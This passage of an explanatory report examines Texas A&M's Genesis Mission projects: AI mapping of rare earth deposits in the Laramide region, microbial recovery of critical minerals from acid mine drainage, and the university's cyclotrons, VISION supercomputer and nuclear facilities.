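### The Laramide and Round Top

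Texas A&M University says the project will focus on regions influenced by the Laramide, a period of mountain building about 80 to 40 million years ago that helped form the Rocky Mountains. Geologists usually attribute it to an oceanic plate that slid under western North America at an unusually shallow angle, which compressed and faulted the crust far inland. The Colorado Mineral Belt, a strip of ore deposits running diagonally across the Colorado Rockies, began to form in this period.

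The university doesn't name the deposits the team will learn from. Round Top, a mountain near Sierra Blanca in far West Texas, is an obvious candidate. The Congressional Research Service names four advanced rare earth exploration projects in the United States, and Round Top is the only one in Perez's study region. The others are in Wyoming, Alaska and Nebraska.

Round Top is a laccolith, a dome of magma that pushed between layers of rock and solidified underground. The Bureau of Economic Geology, the state geological survey, lists research on its rhyolite, a pale volcanic-type rock that is rich in heavy rare earths at this site. AIPG Texas (2026), a society of professional geologists, dates the volcanism in this part of Texas to between 48 and 27 million years ago, mostly after the Laramide compression had ended, so Round Top is not strictly a Laramide deposit.

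The Laramide may still have contributed by leaving faults that later magma followed. The USGS associates rare earth prospects in the region's igneous belt with ancient faults. If magma did follow Laramide faults, the model will need the ages of the rocks and faults as well as the rock types.

Other known sites in the region are quite different from Round Top. USGS's *Concealed Rare Earth Element (REE) Terranes in the Southern Basin and Range* describes sampling carbonatite veins. *Critical minerals in Laramide and Paleogene porphyry polymetallic vein and skarn deposits* (2025) suggests that copper, molybdenum and tungsten deposits in southern New Mexico could also contain rare earths, which a mine might recover as a by-product. A model trained mainly on rhyolite could easily miss both types of deposit.

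### Four kinds of data on one map

The team will combine geological, geochemical, geophysical and satellite data. Each has different strengths:

| Data | What it records | Clue to a deposit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geological | Rock types, ages and faults | Alkaline rocks, carbonatites, paths for magma | Some areas have only coarse maps |
| Geochemical | Elements in rock, soil and stream sediment | Raised levels of rare earths, or of thorium | Samples can be kilometres apart |
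| Geophysical | Magnetism, gravity and gamma rays | Buried igneous rock; thorium near the surface | Different rocks can produce the same signal |
| Satellite | Reflected visible and infrared light | Minerals that hot fluids have altered | Soil and plants hide the rock |

One kind of survey data is rarely enough. On the USGS magnetic map of West Texas printed in The Big Bend Sentinel's *Rare earth minerals discovered on Brewster County ranch* (2025), cool colours can mean that a rock is only weakly magnetic or that it is magnetised in the reverse direction. A geologist would need the rock's age or a sample to tell which. Nearly all the gamma rays an aircraft detects come from the top half-metre or so of ground, so a few metres of gravel can hide a deposit from the detector.

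To put the data on a common map, the team would probably divide the region into square cells and give each cell one value from every dataset. Differences in scale make this difficult. According to a conference paper from IIMP, Peru's institute of mining engineers, comparing rock cores measured in centimetres with geophysical data covering tens or hundreds of metres produces false positives.

A model then uses each cell's values to score it. This is called mineral prospectivity mapping, and geologists did it long before modern AI. *Bayesian deep learning integration of geophysical and drilling data for 3D prediction* (2026) distinguishes between rules that geologists choose themselves and rules that a statistical model learns from known deposits. Perez says his team wants to learn from known deposits.

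One of the simpler methods updates the odds that a cell holds a deposit:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | deposit) / P(evidence | no deposit)

Suppose 60 percent of cells with deposits have high thorium but only 3 percent of other cells do. Finding high thorium then multiplies the odds of a deposit by 20. If a strong magnetic signal multiplies them by 5, the two together multiply them by 100 only if they are independent. Often they aren't, because the same buried intrusion can cause both. A neural network can learn how such clues overlap, but it needs many examples.

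Perez's Texas A&M colleagues on the project are Siddharth Misra in petroleum engineering, Jenny Qiu in mechanical engineering, Qian Yuan in geology and geophysics, and Rubaya Pervin in ocean engineering. Maruti Mudunuru is the investigator at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State. Texas A&M has not said how they will divide the work. A natural split would have Perez and Yuan judge whether the patterns make geological sense while the others work on the measurements and models, but this is a guess.

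### Few deposits and no proof of absence

Most AI classifiers learn from examples of both answers, which here would be places with deposits and places without. Perez's team has only a handful of known deposits and almost no places that geologists can confidently call empty, since a cell with no known deposit may be one where nobody has drilled.

Many developers get around this by picking cells at random and treating them as empty. It works better than one might expect. If x stands for the data about a cell, and c for the share of deposits that people have already found, then

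P(known deposit | x) = c × P(deposit | x)

As long as c is the same everywhere, a model trained to recognise known deposits will rank the cells correctly, although its probabilities will be too low.

c varies a lot because prospectors have searched most thoroughly where rock is exposed, near roads and around old mines. A model can therefore score well by learning where people have looked, and geologists who follow its predictions will then return to the same places. This seems to me the project's hardest problem, because the deposits most worth finding are probably buried under sediment or younger rock.

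*GeoCFM* (2026) describes a model that avoids inventing empty cells by training only on the locations of known deposits. It starts with random points on a map and learns to move them towards places where deposits are likely, given the data around them. Running it many times produces a cloud of points, which is more scattered when the data fit several places than when they favour one. The model beat a range of other methods on all five measures in tests that included USGS survey data. Because it learns from deposits that prospectors found, it does not remove the bias in where they searched.

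Another approach is to train a model on maps before using the few labels. In *Masked Mineral Modeling* (2025), Nair, Coleman and colleagues hid parts of a map of mineral resources in the 48 contiguous states and trained a model to fill in the gaps. This turns one large map into many training examples. Perez's team could do something similar with its geophysical data, which cover far more ground than the known deposits.

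### A million cells and a hundred deposits

Even a very good model would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a map covers an area about the size of Texas and New Mexico combined, divided into a million cells of one square kilometre each, and 100 of those cells hold deposits. A model that flags 90 percent of the cells with deposits and 1 percent of the empty ones would flag 90 deposits and about 10,000 empty cells.

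| | Deposit | No deposit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

Only 0.9 percent of the flagged cells contain deposits, but that is about 90 times the 0.01 percent expected from picking cells at random. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here because a model that never flagged anything would classify 99.99 percent of the cells correctly.

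A deep hole can cost $500,000, according to Rusch in *Mines selected for 2 Genesis Mission projects* (2026), an article from the Colorado School of Mines. Drilling all 10,089 flagged cells at that price would cost about $5 billion, so geologists would first narrow them down with cheaper methods, such as visiting the sites and collecting samples. If this follow-up kept 80 percent of the real deposits and ruled out 95 percent of the false alarms, 72 deposits and about 500 empty cells would remain, and roughly one hole in eight would hit a deposit.

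Marek Locmelis, an economic geologist at UT Austin, calls exploration "a search space reduction exercise" on his Jackson School of Geosciences profile. The example fits that description well because the model is meant to do the first round of narrowing.

The team could not measure the 1 percent false alarm rate directly, because some of the 9,999 supposedly empty cells might hold the undiscovered deposits the project hopes to find.

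### Why tests must hold out whole regions

Researchers usually test a model by hiding some of the data at random, training the model on the rest and measuring how well it predicts the hidden part. On a map, this overstates the model's accuracy because neighbouring cells have similar rocks and magnetic readings, and one deposit can cover several cells. If half of Round Top's cells are in the training data, a model can identify the other half without having learned anything useful about rare earths.

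Perez's team could fix this by holding out whole regions, for example by training on Colorado and New Mexico, testing on West Texas, and then rotating which region is held out. *GeoCFM* separated its training and test areas in this way. *Gold Exploration using Representations from a Multispectral Autoencoder* (2026) also reports that its satellite method generalised to unseen regions, although it had only 63 images.

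With so few deposits, the results will be imprecise. If a test region has four deposits and the model finds three, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. A poor result would also be hard to interpret, since a model trained on carbonatites in New Mexico might fail at Round Top, where the geology is different. The team should probably report results separately for each type of deposit, even if some types have only one or two examples.

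### What similar projects have achieved

The largest comparable effort is CriticalMAAS, a programme that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran with the USGS. A typical USGS mineral assessment takes two years and covers one type of deposit in one part of the country. DARPA (2025) reported that AI tools had cut the workflow to two and a half days in intensive workshops. The teams ran a dozen pilot assessments, including a national one for rare earths in peralkaline rocks and carbonatites.

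Much of this impressive gain came from automating the extraction of data from old maps and documents. Perez's team has to extract the same kind of data. But the two and a half days don't include the scientific review an assessment needs before the USGS can publish it, and the comparison doesn't measure how many deposits the tools find. SRI, which built one of the tools, says USGS geologists are now using it for critical mineral assessments.

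*DEEP-SEAM* is closer to Perez's project in subject. It predicts where rare earths may occur in part of South Australia, using the same four kinds of data plus topography. It also had few known deposits to work from and far more empty cells than occupied ones.

Physical tests are scarcer. NETL, a DOE laboratory, checked its AI-based assessment of rare earths in coal against samples from the Brook Mine, owned by its partner Ramaco. That is better evidence than a score on old maps, but coal is very different from the igneous rocks around Round Top. The tests of *GeoCFM* and the DARPA workshops used existing data and did not include drilling at new targets.

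The Colorado School of Mines leads another Genesis project, AGAPEX, which will rank possible next steps in exploration, such as a survey or a drill hole, by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost. Its two test areas, in Arizona and at the La Plata project in Colorado, are both in the part of the country that interests Perez, and the team includes a mining company. The two projects could complement each other, with Perez's model used to choose districts and AGAPEX used to choose what to do in them.

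### What nine months can settle

By the end of Phase I, Perez's team could reasonably have a combined dataset, a model tested on held-out regions and a ranked list of places to investigate. The fairest way to measure what the AI adds would be to compare it with a simple rule, such as flagging every mapped alkaline intrusion near a major fault. If the model finds no more of the held-out deposits than the rule when both flag the same number of map cells, it is not worth scaling up.

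The budget is too small for much drilling. The largest Phase I award would pay for only one and a half deep holes, with nothing left for research. Even mapping and sampling are expensive on this scale. The USGS and the Texas Bureau of Economic Geology put about $300,000 into such work in three areas of West Texas.

Only fieldwork can establish whether a high-scoring cell contains rare earths. Geologists would first sample the surface, then drill to find out how deep the deposit goes and how much it holds. Laboratory tests would then show whether a company could separate the elements at a reasonable cost. Chu's project looks at whether microbes could help with recovery. The search can end at any of these stages, and success takes a long time. The Big Bend Sentinel reported in June 2025 that a mine at Round Top was still years away.

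The USGS is still collecting data through its national mapping programme, Earth MRI, so the team could get some evidence from fieldwork without paying for it. If Perez's team published its ranked map before the next results from West Texas came out, anyone could check whether the high-scoring cells had more rare earths than the others.

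## Finding and recovering critical minerals with microbes

Kung-Hui Chu's project also concerns critical minerals, but it starts with known sites, namely old mines that leak acidic, metal-rich water. Chu's team can sample this water directly, while Perez's team would need to drill to confirm a buried deposit. The harder questions are how much metal the water carries in a year and whether microbes could help recover it. AIM-BioCM (AI-Guided Map for Biomining of Critical Minerals) should help answer both.

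### How microbes dissolve rock

Biomining is the use of microbes to extract metals from ore or waste. Most commercial operations rely on microbes that live on iron and sulfur. They get energy by taking an electron from dissolved iron and passing it to oxygen:

4 Fe²⁺ + O₂ + 4 H⁺ → 4 Fe³⁺ + 2 H₂O

The product, ferric iron (Fe³⁺), attacks many sulfide minerals. With chalcopyrite, a common copper ore, the reaction is

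CuFeS₂ + 4 Fe³⁺ → Cu²⁺ + 5 Fe²⁺ + 2 S

The copper dissolves, and the iron returns to the form the microbes can use again. A small amount of iron can therefore dissolve a lot of ore as long as air gets in. Other microbes turn the leftover sulfur into sulfuric acid, which keeps the metals in solution:

2 S + 3 O₂ + 2 H₂O → 2 H₂SO₄

Much the same happens by accident in abandoned mines. Digging exposes pyrite, an iron sulfide, to air and water, and ferric iron breaks it down:

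FeS₂ + 14 Fe³⁺ + 8 H₂O → 15 Fe²⁺ + 2 SO₄²⁻ + 16 H⁺

The acid then leaches other metals, including rare earths, from the rock it passes through, and the polluted water that results is called acid mine drainage. In a sense, the microbes have already done the first step of biomining.

Rare earth ores are more difficult because many of them are phosphates or carbonates, which contain no sulfur or iron for the microbes to live on. Some microbes can dissolve them anyway by feeding on sugar and releasing organic acids. For monazite, a rare earth phosphate, the basic reaction is

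LnPO₄ + 3 H⁺ → Ln³⁺ + H₃PO₄

where Ln stands for any of the lanthanides. The acid molecules can also bind to the freed metal and stop it from settling out again. But someone has to pay for the sugar.

### From copper heaps to rare earths

Microbial recovery has succeeded mainly with copper. Companies pile up crushed ore, trickle acid through the heap and collect the copper from the liquid that runs out. Microbes contribute up to 20 percent of the world's copper supply, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Cornell Unlocks Bacteria’s Power for Enhanced Rock Weathering* (2025).

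In gold mining, microbes usually prepare the ore rather than dissolve the gold. Some ores contain tiny grains of gold enclosed in sulfide minerals, where the cyanide that normally dissolves gold can't reach them. Microbes break down the sulfide so the cyanide can reach the gold.

Terrafame's mine in Finland produces nickel and zinc by bioleaching, so AZoLifeSciences' report that no known microbes currently extract metals other than copper is too strong, though it is much closer to the truth for rare earths. In a review, Banta, Park and colleagues find that biological methods can save energy when leaching low-grade material and reduce the need for solvents when separating similar metals. They conclude that both uses need more development before they can work on an industrial scale with unconventional sources such as mine waste.

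Several groups are trying to make better acid producers. At the University of Queensland, engineers start with fungi that already grow at mines and modify them to tolerate toxic conditions. As Xinhua's *Engineered "super fungi" offer greener way to recover critical minerals* (2026) explains, the fungi grow in bioreactors and release organic acids that break down tailings, the ground-up rock left after processing. Scientific Frontline's *Engineered yeast gives the U.S. a green edge* (2026) describes yeast that makes oxalic acid. This acid is useful for purification because it combines with dissolved rare earths to form a solid:

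2 Ln³⁺ + 3 C₂O₄²⁻ → Ln₂(C₂O₄)₃

The metal in mine drainage is already dissolved, so recovering it requires a different kind of microbe, one that helps remove metal from water. Many bacteria secrete small molecules called siderophores to collect iron. Skeba, Snyder and Maltman (2023), in *Metallophore Activity toward the Rare Earth Elements by Bacteria*, identified eight strains, mostly from sites affected by coal mine drainage, whose secretions also bind rare earths. The binding did not follow the size of the metal ions, which is one of the few differences between neighbouring rare earths. This suggests that simple chemical rules won't predict which microbe binds which metal.

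Researchers can also engineer the binding sites. *Recovery of Rare Earth Elements from Low-Grade Feedstock Leachates Using Engineered Bacteria* describes *E. coli* with 16 copies of a rare earth-binding tag attached to a protein on the cell surface. These cells performed better than unmodified cells on liquids leached from real mine tailings and rare earth deposits.

A third option is to remove the unwanted metals and leave the rare earths in the water. Some Appalachian mine drainage contains more than 2,000 micrograms of rare earths per litre, but also a lot of other metal. In *Microbiological Mining of Critical Minerals is Altered by Community Modifying Metal Enrichments* (2025), researchers grew microbial cultures that tolerate aluminium. By the end of the experiment, the cultures were turning aluminium into a solid while the rare earths stayed dissolved, which left a cleaner liquid to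 process.

Results like these are hard to compare because they measure different things. At Southern Illinois University, for instance, researchers used algae to double the concentration of rare earths, according to SIU (2026). A higher concentration makes later processing easier, but the recovery rate is

recovery = (product concentration × product mass) / (starting concentration × starting mass)

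Suppose a kilogram of coal waste contains 0.5 grams of rare earths and a process doubles the concentration. The process has recovered 80 percent of the metal if it yields 400 grams of product, but only 20 percent if it yields 100 grams. A company would need to know the recovery rate, processing time and cost before deciding whether to build a plant.

### What AIM-BioCM would build

Texas A&M University says the AIM-BioCM team will combine data about microorganisms, water movement and mineral chemistry to help scientists locate and recover critical minerals. The project targets rare earths and hundreds of acid mine drainage sites, according to Emory News' *Emory scientists selected for U.S. Genesis Mission awards to speed discovery* (2026).

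The Department of Energy lists the partners without their roles. Emory's Yana Bromberg, a computational biologist, leads work on the AI framework that makes the predictions. Bromberg specialises in applying machine learning to metagenomics, the study of all the DNA in a sample at once. The other partners' roles in this table are inferences.

| Institution | Probable contribution | Basis |
|---|---|---|
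| TEES | Microbiology of contaminated water, as well as leading the project | Chu's earlier research |
| Emory University | AI predictions | Emory's announcement |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | Genomics, or models of underground water and chemistry | The laboratory's facilities and other projects |
| US Geological Survey | Records of stream flow and water chemistry | The agency's usual work |
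| Montana State University and University of Montana | Field sites and samples | Montana's many old metal mines |

The Chu Lab works mainly on breaking down pollutants, but it also detects, tracks and counts microbes that matter for water quality and for recovering precious metals. Berkeley Lab lists AIM-BioCM among its projects on underground energy resources, while DOE lists it under critical minerals. This may mean that Berkeley Lab's part concerns water and reactions below ground. The Montana entry is the least certain.

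DOE put Chu's project in the Geological Finders/Keepers focus area. The department has a separate focus area for finding and engineering microbes and proteins that extract metals, so Chu's project will probably help people decide where and how to try biomining rather than design new organisms.

In that focus area, the U.S. Department of Energy asked for "the integration of hydrologic and geochemical findings with microbial genomics" in reactive transport models. These calculate how water carries a substance along while reactions add or remove it. For a metal in water flowing in one direction, the standard equation is

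∂C/∂t = −v ∂C/∂x + D ∂²C/∂x² + R

where C is the metal's concentration, t is time, x is distance along the flow, v is the speed of the water, D measures how much the metal spreads out and R is the rate at which reactions add metal. If microbes are dissolving a mineral, one simple choice for R is

R = k B (1 − C/Cₛ)

Here B is the amount of active microbes, k is how fast a given amount of them works and Cₛ is the concentration at which the mineral stops dissolving.

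Hydrological measurements give v and D. Geochemistry gives C and helps determine Cₛ, which depends on the minerals and the acidity. Microbial data should give B and k, but these are the hardest to obtain, because a DNA sample shows which microbes are present, not how fast they work. AI would probably help most here. A model could learn from well-studied sites how genes, temperature and acidity relate to measured rates, then estimate the rates at sites where nobody has measured them.

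If Chu's team builds the map this way, a user could click on a mine and see the estimated amount of each rare earth leaving it per year, with an uncertainty range. The map could also show whether the local microbes are likely to help or hinder recovery, and which recovery method to test first. DOE mentions "projections of recovery options" in its call, so the map will probably include some advice on methods. A state agency that already treats mine water could use such a map to choose five pilot sites from several hundred.

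In *Targeted Biomining and Machine Learning Approaches in Critical Minerals*, Terra, Gulliver and Trun (2024) combined chemistry, microbiology and machine learning at a single treatment system for coal mine drainage. They note that such systems in Pennsylvania can concentrate critical minerals to levels comparable to mined ores. A useful map would therefore include the sludge in treatment ponds as well as the water. In *Recursive Modeling Connects Geochemistry and Genomics in Critical Minerals Characterization*, Terra, Gulliver and colleagues later developed a model that links geochemical and genomic data from coal mine drainage. AIM-BioCM would add water flow and many more sites.

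### Why flow matters as much as concentration

A stream's load, the amount of metal it carries, is the metal's concentration multiplied by the flow. Suppose a stream contains 100 micrograms of rare earths per litre and flows at 50 litres a second. It carries 5,000 micrograms, or 5 milligrams, a second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the load is about 158 kilograms a year.

Here is how that stream compares with two other invented sources:

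| Source | Concentration | Flow | Metal per year | Water per kilogram of metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seep from a mine | 2,000 µg/L | 0.5 L/s | 32 kg | 0.5 million litres |
| Stream | 100 µg/L | 50 L/s | 158 kg | 10 million litres |
| River | 5 µg/L | 2,000 L/s | 315 kg | 200 million litres |

A map based only on concentration or only on load would be a poor guide. The seep would rank first by concentration and is cheap to treat, but it yields very little. The river would rank first by load, but nobody is likely to treat 200 million litres of water for a kilogram of rare earths. The mix of metals matters just as much. At the 2025 oxide prices, 158 kilograms would be worth about $160 if it were all lanthanum and $160,000 if it were all terbium.

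Measuring flow also helps to find where the metal comes from. For example, the stream might carry 20 litres a second at 150 micrograms per litre above an old waste heap, and 50 litres a second at 100 micrograms per litre below it. The load rises from 3 to 5 milligrams a second, so about 63 kilograms of metal a year enter along that stretch. Concentration measurements alone would miss this, because the concentration falls by a third.

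*Kent State Researcher Selected for US Department of Energy Genesis Mission Award* (Kent State Today, 2026) describes a related project that will use 50 years of water-quality records to locate copper, cobalt and manganese. That project also involves the Geological Survey and Berkeley Lab. The two teams could share much of their water data, and comparing the projects would show how much Chu's microbial data add.

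### Samples from different places and times

Combining old datasets is risky because the people who collected them rarely measured everything at the same time and place. One group may have sampled the microbes in August, another the chemistry in April, and a gauge downstream may have recorded the flow.

Suppose the example stream runs at 90 litres a second with 40 micrograms per litre in the wet half of the year, and at 10 litres a second with 160 micrograms per litre in the dry half. The average flow is still 50 litres a second and the average concentration is still 100 micrograms per litre. Multiplying the averages gives 158 kilograms a year, but the actual load is 82 kilograms because the water is most dilute when the flow is highest.

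Microbes vary at least as much. *Taxonomic and functional diversity of microbial community from a mining environment* compares samples from one mine, whose tailings dam had received about 90 million tonnes of waste. The researchers estimated 370 kinds of microbe in the dam's water, 1,988 in its sediment and 2,375 in the acid drainage. A model that treated any one of these samples as typical of the site would be wrong about the diversity of the other two.

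The usual solution is to collect new data consistently. EMSL, a DOE laboratory for molecular science, is planning a sampling campaign on the release of critical minerals from sediments. EMSL's *Unconventional Critical* says it will add standardised results to a shared database so that AI models can apply what they learn at one site to others. This would help Chu's team a lot in the long run, but probably not within nine months. In Phase I, the team could give more weight to sites where someone measured flow, chemistry and DNA on the same day, even if that leaves far fewer than hundreds of sites.

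### What DNA leaves out

*Insights into the microbiome of mine drainage from the Mária mine* (Hagarová and Kupka, 2025) reports a DNA survey that found 378,023 different genes in the water from one Slovak mine. A gene for oxidising iron shows that a microbe could oxidise iron, but not that it is doing so. The microbe may be dormant, short of oxygen or dead, since DNA can outlast the cell it came from.

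Measuring RNA, the working copies that cells make of the genes they are using, gives a better idea of activity, and measuring proteins is better still. Both are more expensive to measure, and they break down quickly, so old samples are unlikely to contain them. Skeba and colleagues avoided the problem by growing the bacteria and testing directly whether they bound rare earths, but many microbes don't grow in a laboratory.

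Many of the genes are also unfamiliar. *Mining with Microbes*, from BRIMM, a mining research institute at the University of British Columbia, reports that 80 percent of the microbes in some samples from mining sites were new to science. Software that predicts what a gene does by comparing it with known genes will often find no similar ones, so Bromberg's experience should be valuable here.

Testing this many genes also produces false links. If a team tests 378,023 genes for a link with rare earth levels and accepts any result that would occur by chance one time in a thousand, about 378 genes will appear linked even if none are. A few hundred sites are too few to separate the real links from the false ones. The team could reduce the problem by grouping genes into a few dozen functions, such as iron oxidation or siderophore production, before training the model.

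A more basic doubt is whether the DNA is worth collecting. Zhang, Trun and colleagues (2026) write in *Microbial diversity in mine drainage* that the chemistry of the drainage determines which microbes live in it. If so, the microbes may provide little information about the metals beyond what a much cheaper chemical test would.

This objection is fairly strong for finding metals but weaker for recovering them. *Effect of Introduction of Exogenous Strain Acidithiobacillus thiooxidans A01*, a study of copper ore, cites earlier research in which leaching efficiency varied with the starting microbial community. Knowing which microbes are present could therefore help predict how well biomining will work, even if it doesn't improve estimates of how much metal is there. Chu's team can test whether the microbial data improve either prediction by training the model with and without them and comparing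 the results for regions left out of the training data.

### Slow reactions and field conditions

Biological leaching is often slow. If microbes dissolve 1 percent of the remaining metal each day, they take about 69 days to dissolve half of it and about 230 days to dissolve 90 percent. A 230-day experiment would take up most of Phase I and leave no time to repeat it. The team will probably have to rely on existing rate measurements or short laboratory tests.

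Those tests may poorly predict results at a real mine. In a flask, researchers control the temperature, grind the rock finely and keep out competing microbes. In a waste heap, water follows a few channels and misses much of the rock, winter slows the microbes, and local species may crowd out an introduced one. The copper study also reports that changes in temperature and acidity during leaching alter the microbial community and therefore the dissolution rate. A single laboratory value of k would therefore be wrong for much of the year.

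Part of the solution may be to use the microbes already there, which would avoid releasing engineered organisms into streams. According to the same study, mixed communities tend to be tougher and better at oxidising sulfides than single species, which is a reason to map natural communities.

Other groups are moving their experiments outdoors. Arizona State University's *Recovering critical minerals from waste* (2026) describes tests of biological methods at an abandoned mine near Prescott. It also describes a reactor in which a film of bacteria turns dissolved metals into tiny, collectable particles. Reactors are easier to control than heaps or streams, but they cost more to build and run.

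Drainage treatment plants may be the best places to start. Their operators already pay to pump the water, neutralise the acid and dispose of the sludge, so revenue from rare earths would have to cover only the extra cost of recovering them. If AIM-BioCM can identify which plants receive enough valuable metal to justify a trial, it could be useful well before anyone can predict exactly what the microbes will do.

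## The people, facilities and computing Texas A&amp;M brings

The four projects rely on Texas A&M mainly for people. The university also has two particle accelerators, a research reactor and a large supercomputer, and it would be easy to assume that a national AI programme will use all of them. Only some have a known part in a Genesis project:

| Resource | Known link to the Genesis projects |
|---|---|
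| Eleven named researchers | Members of the four teams |
| Jonas Karthein's ion trap | Phase I testbed |
| The Cyclotron Institute's two accelerators | Possible use in Phase II |
| VISION, a supercomputer | A mention in the university's announcement |
| Nuclear Engineering and Science Center | A photograph in the announcement |
| IGNITE, a planned AI computing platform | None; the State of Texas pays for it |
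| ARM-MIP, a robotic metals laboratory | None; the National Science Foundation pays for it |
| Part in running Los Alamos and Pantex | None |

### The researchers

The eleven come from nine disciplines. Six are engineers or computer scientists, and five belong to the College of Arts and Sciences.

| Project | Texas A&M researchers | Disciplines |
|---|---|---|
| SHIELD | Yang Liu, Shuiwang Ji | Nuclear engineering; computer science |
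| Digital twins | Jonas Karthein, Dan Melconian, Abhishek Roy | Physics (two); statistics |
| Rare earth deposits | Nicholas Perez, Qian Yuan, Siddharth Misra, Jenny Qiu, Rubaya Pervin | Geology and geophysics (two); petroleum, mechanical and ocean engineering |
| AIM-BioCM | Kung-Hui Chu | Civil and environmental engineering |

There may be a twelfth, because Texas A&M University counts five colleagues on Perez's team but names only four. These totals don't include Grigory Rogachev, the physicist on Florida State's project, or the students and postdoctoral researchers who will probably do much of the daily work.

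Argonne provides much of the AI expertise for the digital twins, and Emory provides much of it for AIM-BioCM. Texas A&M's main contribution to both projects is knowledge of the subject, such as how an ion trap behaves or which microbes live in polluted water. SHIELD is the exception, since Liu's group builds AI agents and Ji adapts the language models.

### Two cyclotrons

Karthein and Melconian both belong to the Cyclotron Institute, which leads the digital twin project. A cyclotron keeps ions circling in a magnetic field, at the same frequency f = qB / (2πm) as in an ion trap. A voltage that alternates at that frequency pushes the ions every time they cross a gap, so they speed up and spiral outwards. At the edge of the magnet, at radius r, their energy is

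E = (qBr)² / (2m)

Physicists combine the strength and size of the magnet into a single number, K. For an ion that has lost Z electrons and has A protons and neutrons, the highest energy the magnet allows, in millions of electronvolts (MeV), is about

E = K Z² / A

The institute's cyclotrons are the K500, which has a superconducting magnet, and the smaller K150. An argon-40 ion that has lost ten electrons could reach about 1,250 MeV in the K500 and 375 MeV in the K150.

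When one of these beams hits a target, the collisions can produce rare isotopes, and Karthein studies radioactive atoms and molecules made this way. The institute also makes astatine-211, a short-lived isotope that medical researchers are testing as a cancer treatment. Engineers use the beams to test spacecraft electronics, because a single fast ion can flip a bit in a memory chip or destroy a component. The institute has supplied radiation data for both robotic and human missions, according to Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M is leading the way to the stars* (2026). The university's regents approved an expansion of the institute early in 2026.

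The published Phase I plan needs Karthein's trap at Texas A&M and the laser setup at MIT, and doesn't mention any beam time on the cyclotrons. The cyclotrons would matter more in Phase II, when Melconian would lead a site at Texas A&M. If the digital twin shortened tuning there, the hours saved could go to any cyclotron user, including people testing spacecraft parts.

### VISION and its short time at the top

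Texas A&M University has a supercomputer called VISION, which its Genesis announcement describes as "recently ranked as the nation's most powerful academic supercomputer". Nvidia built the machine, which is in a data centre on the university's west campus. It cost $45 million and has 760 Nvidia H200 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, according to the Texas A&M University System's *Texas A&M System Home to Nation's Fastest University Supercomputer*.

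VISION ranked 66th on the June 2026 TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers, with a measured speed of 34.82 petaflops, or about 35 million billion calculations a second. Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M supercomputer named most powerful among US universities* (2026) reports that VISION placed 24 spots above the next system run by a US university.

The ranking test has a computer solve a huge set of simultaneous equations. VISION solved 3,543,040 of them. The number of calculations for N equations is about

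(2/3) N³ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹

which at 34.82 petaflops takes roughly 14 minutes. The numbers in the equations fill about 100 terabytes, nearly all of the 107 terabytes of memory on the GPUs. The test is a good measure of what the whole machine can do on one large calculation with high numerical precision. It is a poorer guide to AI work, which usually needs less precision and runs on a small part of the machine.

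VISION held the national title when the university claimed it in the July announcement, but has since lost it. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) reports that UT Austin's Horizon ranked 24th in the world in November at 132 petaflops, almost four times VISION's speed.

Neither the announcement nor *Vision*, the Texas A&M University System's website for the machine, commits VISION to Genesis work. Researchers in any discipline at the System's 12 universities and eight state agencies can apply to use it, one project at a time, so all four teams could apply. In an interview reported in *Molecular discovery speeds up at Texas A&M supercomputing* (Stevens, 2026), Vince Kellen, the System's chief information officer, said that much of the work on the System's clusters will involve molecules, and that calculations that used to take five months now take a week. Fluid dynamics, which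 is closer to Liu's work, is among the subjects to come next.

The teams probably need only a little of VISION. The most demanding job may be Ji's adaptation of open-source language models for SHIELD. Retraining every parameter of a model takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.12 terabytes. Each of VISION's 95 nodes has eight GPUs with a total of 1.13 terabytes, which is slightly too little once the training data are loaded. Two nodes should be enough, and methods that change only a small share of the parameters need less memory. Perez's and Chu's projects are short of deposits and field measurements, and a faster computer wouldn't fix that. Argonne will handle the high-performance computing for the digital twins.

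IGNITE might suit SHIELD better in the long run. Texas A&M Engineering (2026) announced on 24 July that TEES, which leads SHIELD, had chosen Dell to build this second system with AMD chips in a Dallas data centre. Projects with different security requirements will share the hardware under strict access controls, which matter to SHIELD because reactor companies care a great deal about who can see their designs. But IGNITE was not yet available in November, and SHIELD plans for companies to run the AI on their own computers.

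### The nuclear engineering facilities

The Nuclear Engineering and Science Center appears in the Genesis announcement only in a photograph, with a caption about AI tools for nuclear systems. The center's one-megawatt research reactor sits in a pool of water. People use it for teaching, making isotopes and exposing samples to neutrons.

SHIELD has no obvious need for it. The project produces calculations and documents, and its first test concerns a fast-neutron reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Measurements from a small water-cooled reactor with slow neutrons would do little to show whether those calculations are right. Westinghouse's large plants also use water, but an AP1000 runs at high pressure and produces about 3,400 times as much heat, and SHIELD's work on those plants concerns stress in hot metal.

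Argonne has a more relevant facility, the Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop, where engineers test components in liquid sodium. The Department of Energy lists it in the RFA among the facilities that support its nuclear work. At Texas A&M, an engineer could practice on the thermal-fluid testbed that Liu has worked on by having an agent model it and then comparing the results with its sensor readings.

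### Los Alamos and Pantex

The Texas A&M University System, the university's parent body, helps run two nuclear weapons sites. Since 2018 it has been a partner, with Battelle and the University of California, in Triad National Security, which operates Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Since 2024 it has also belonged to PanTeXas Deterrence, which is led by the nuclear manufacturer BWXT and operates the Pantex plant near Amarillo, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons.

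Neither role seems relevant to the four projects. Their laboratory partners are Argonne, Pacific Northwest and Berkeley, and the announcement mentions neither Los Alamos nor Pantex. Both sites belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is handling the security-focused Genesis challenges outside the RFA. Los Alamos, like any national laboratory, could have joined a team, but the System's share in the company that runs Los Alamos would not have counted as a partnership.

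Triad's other owners provide an indirect connection, since Battelle operates Pacific Northwest and the University of California operates Berkeley. Those contracts are separate, however, and the researchers more likely found each other through their research subjects than through the laboratories' operators.

### A metals laboratory with its own funding

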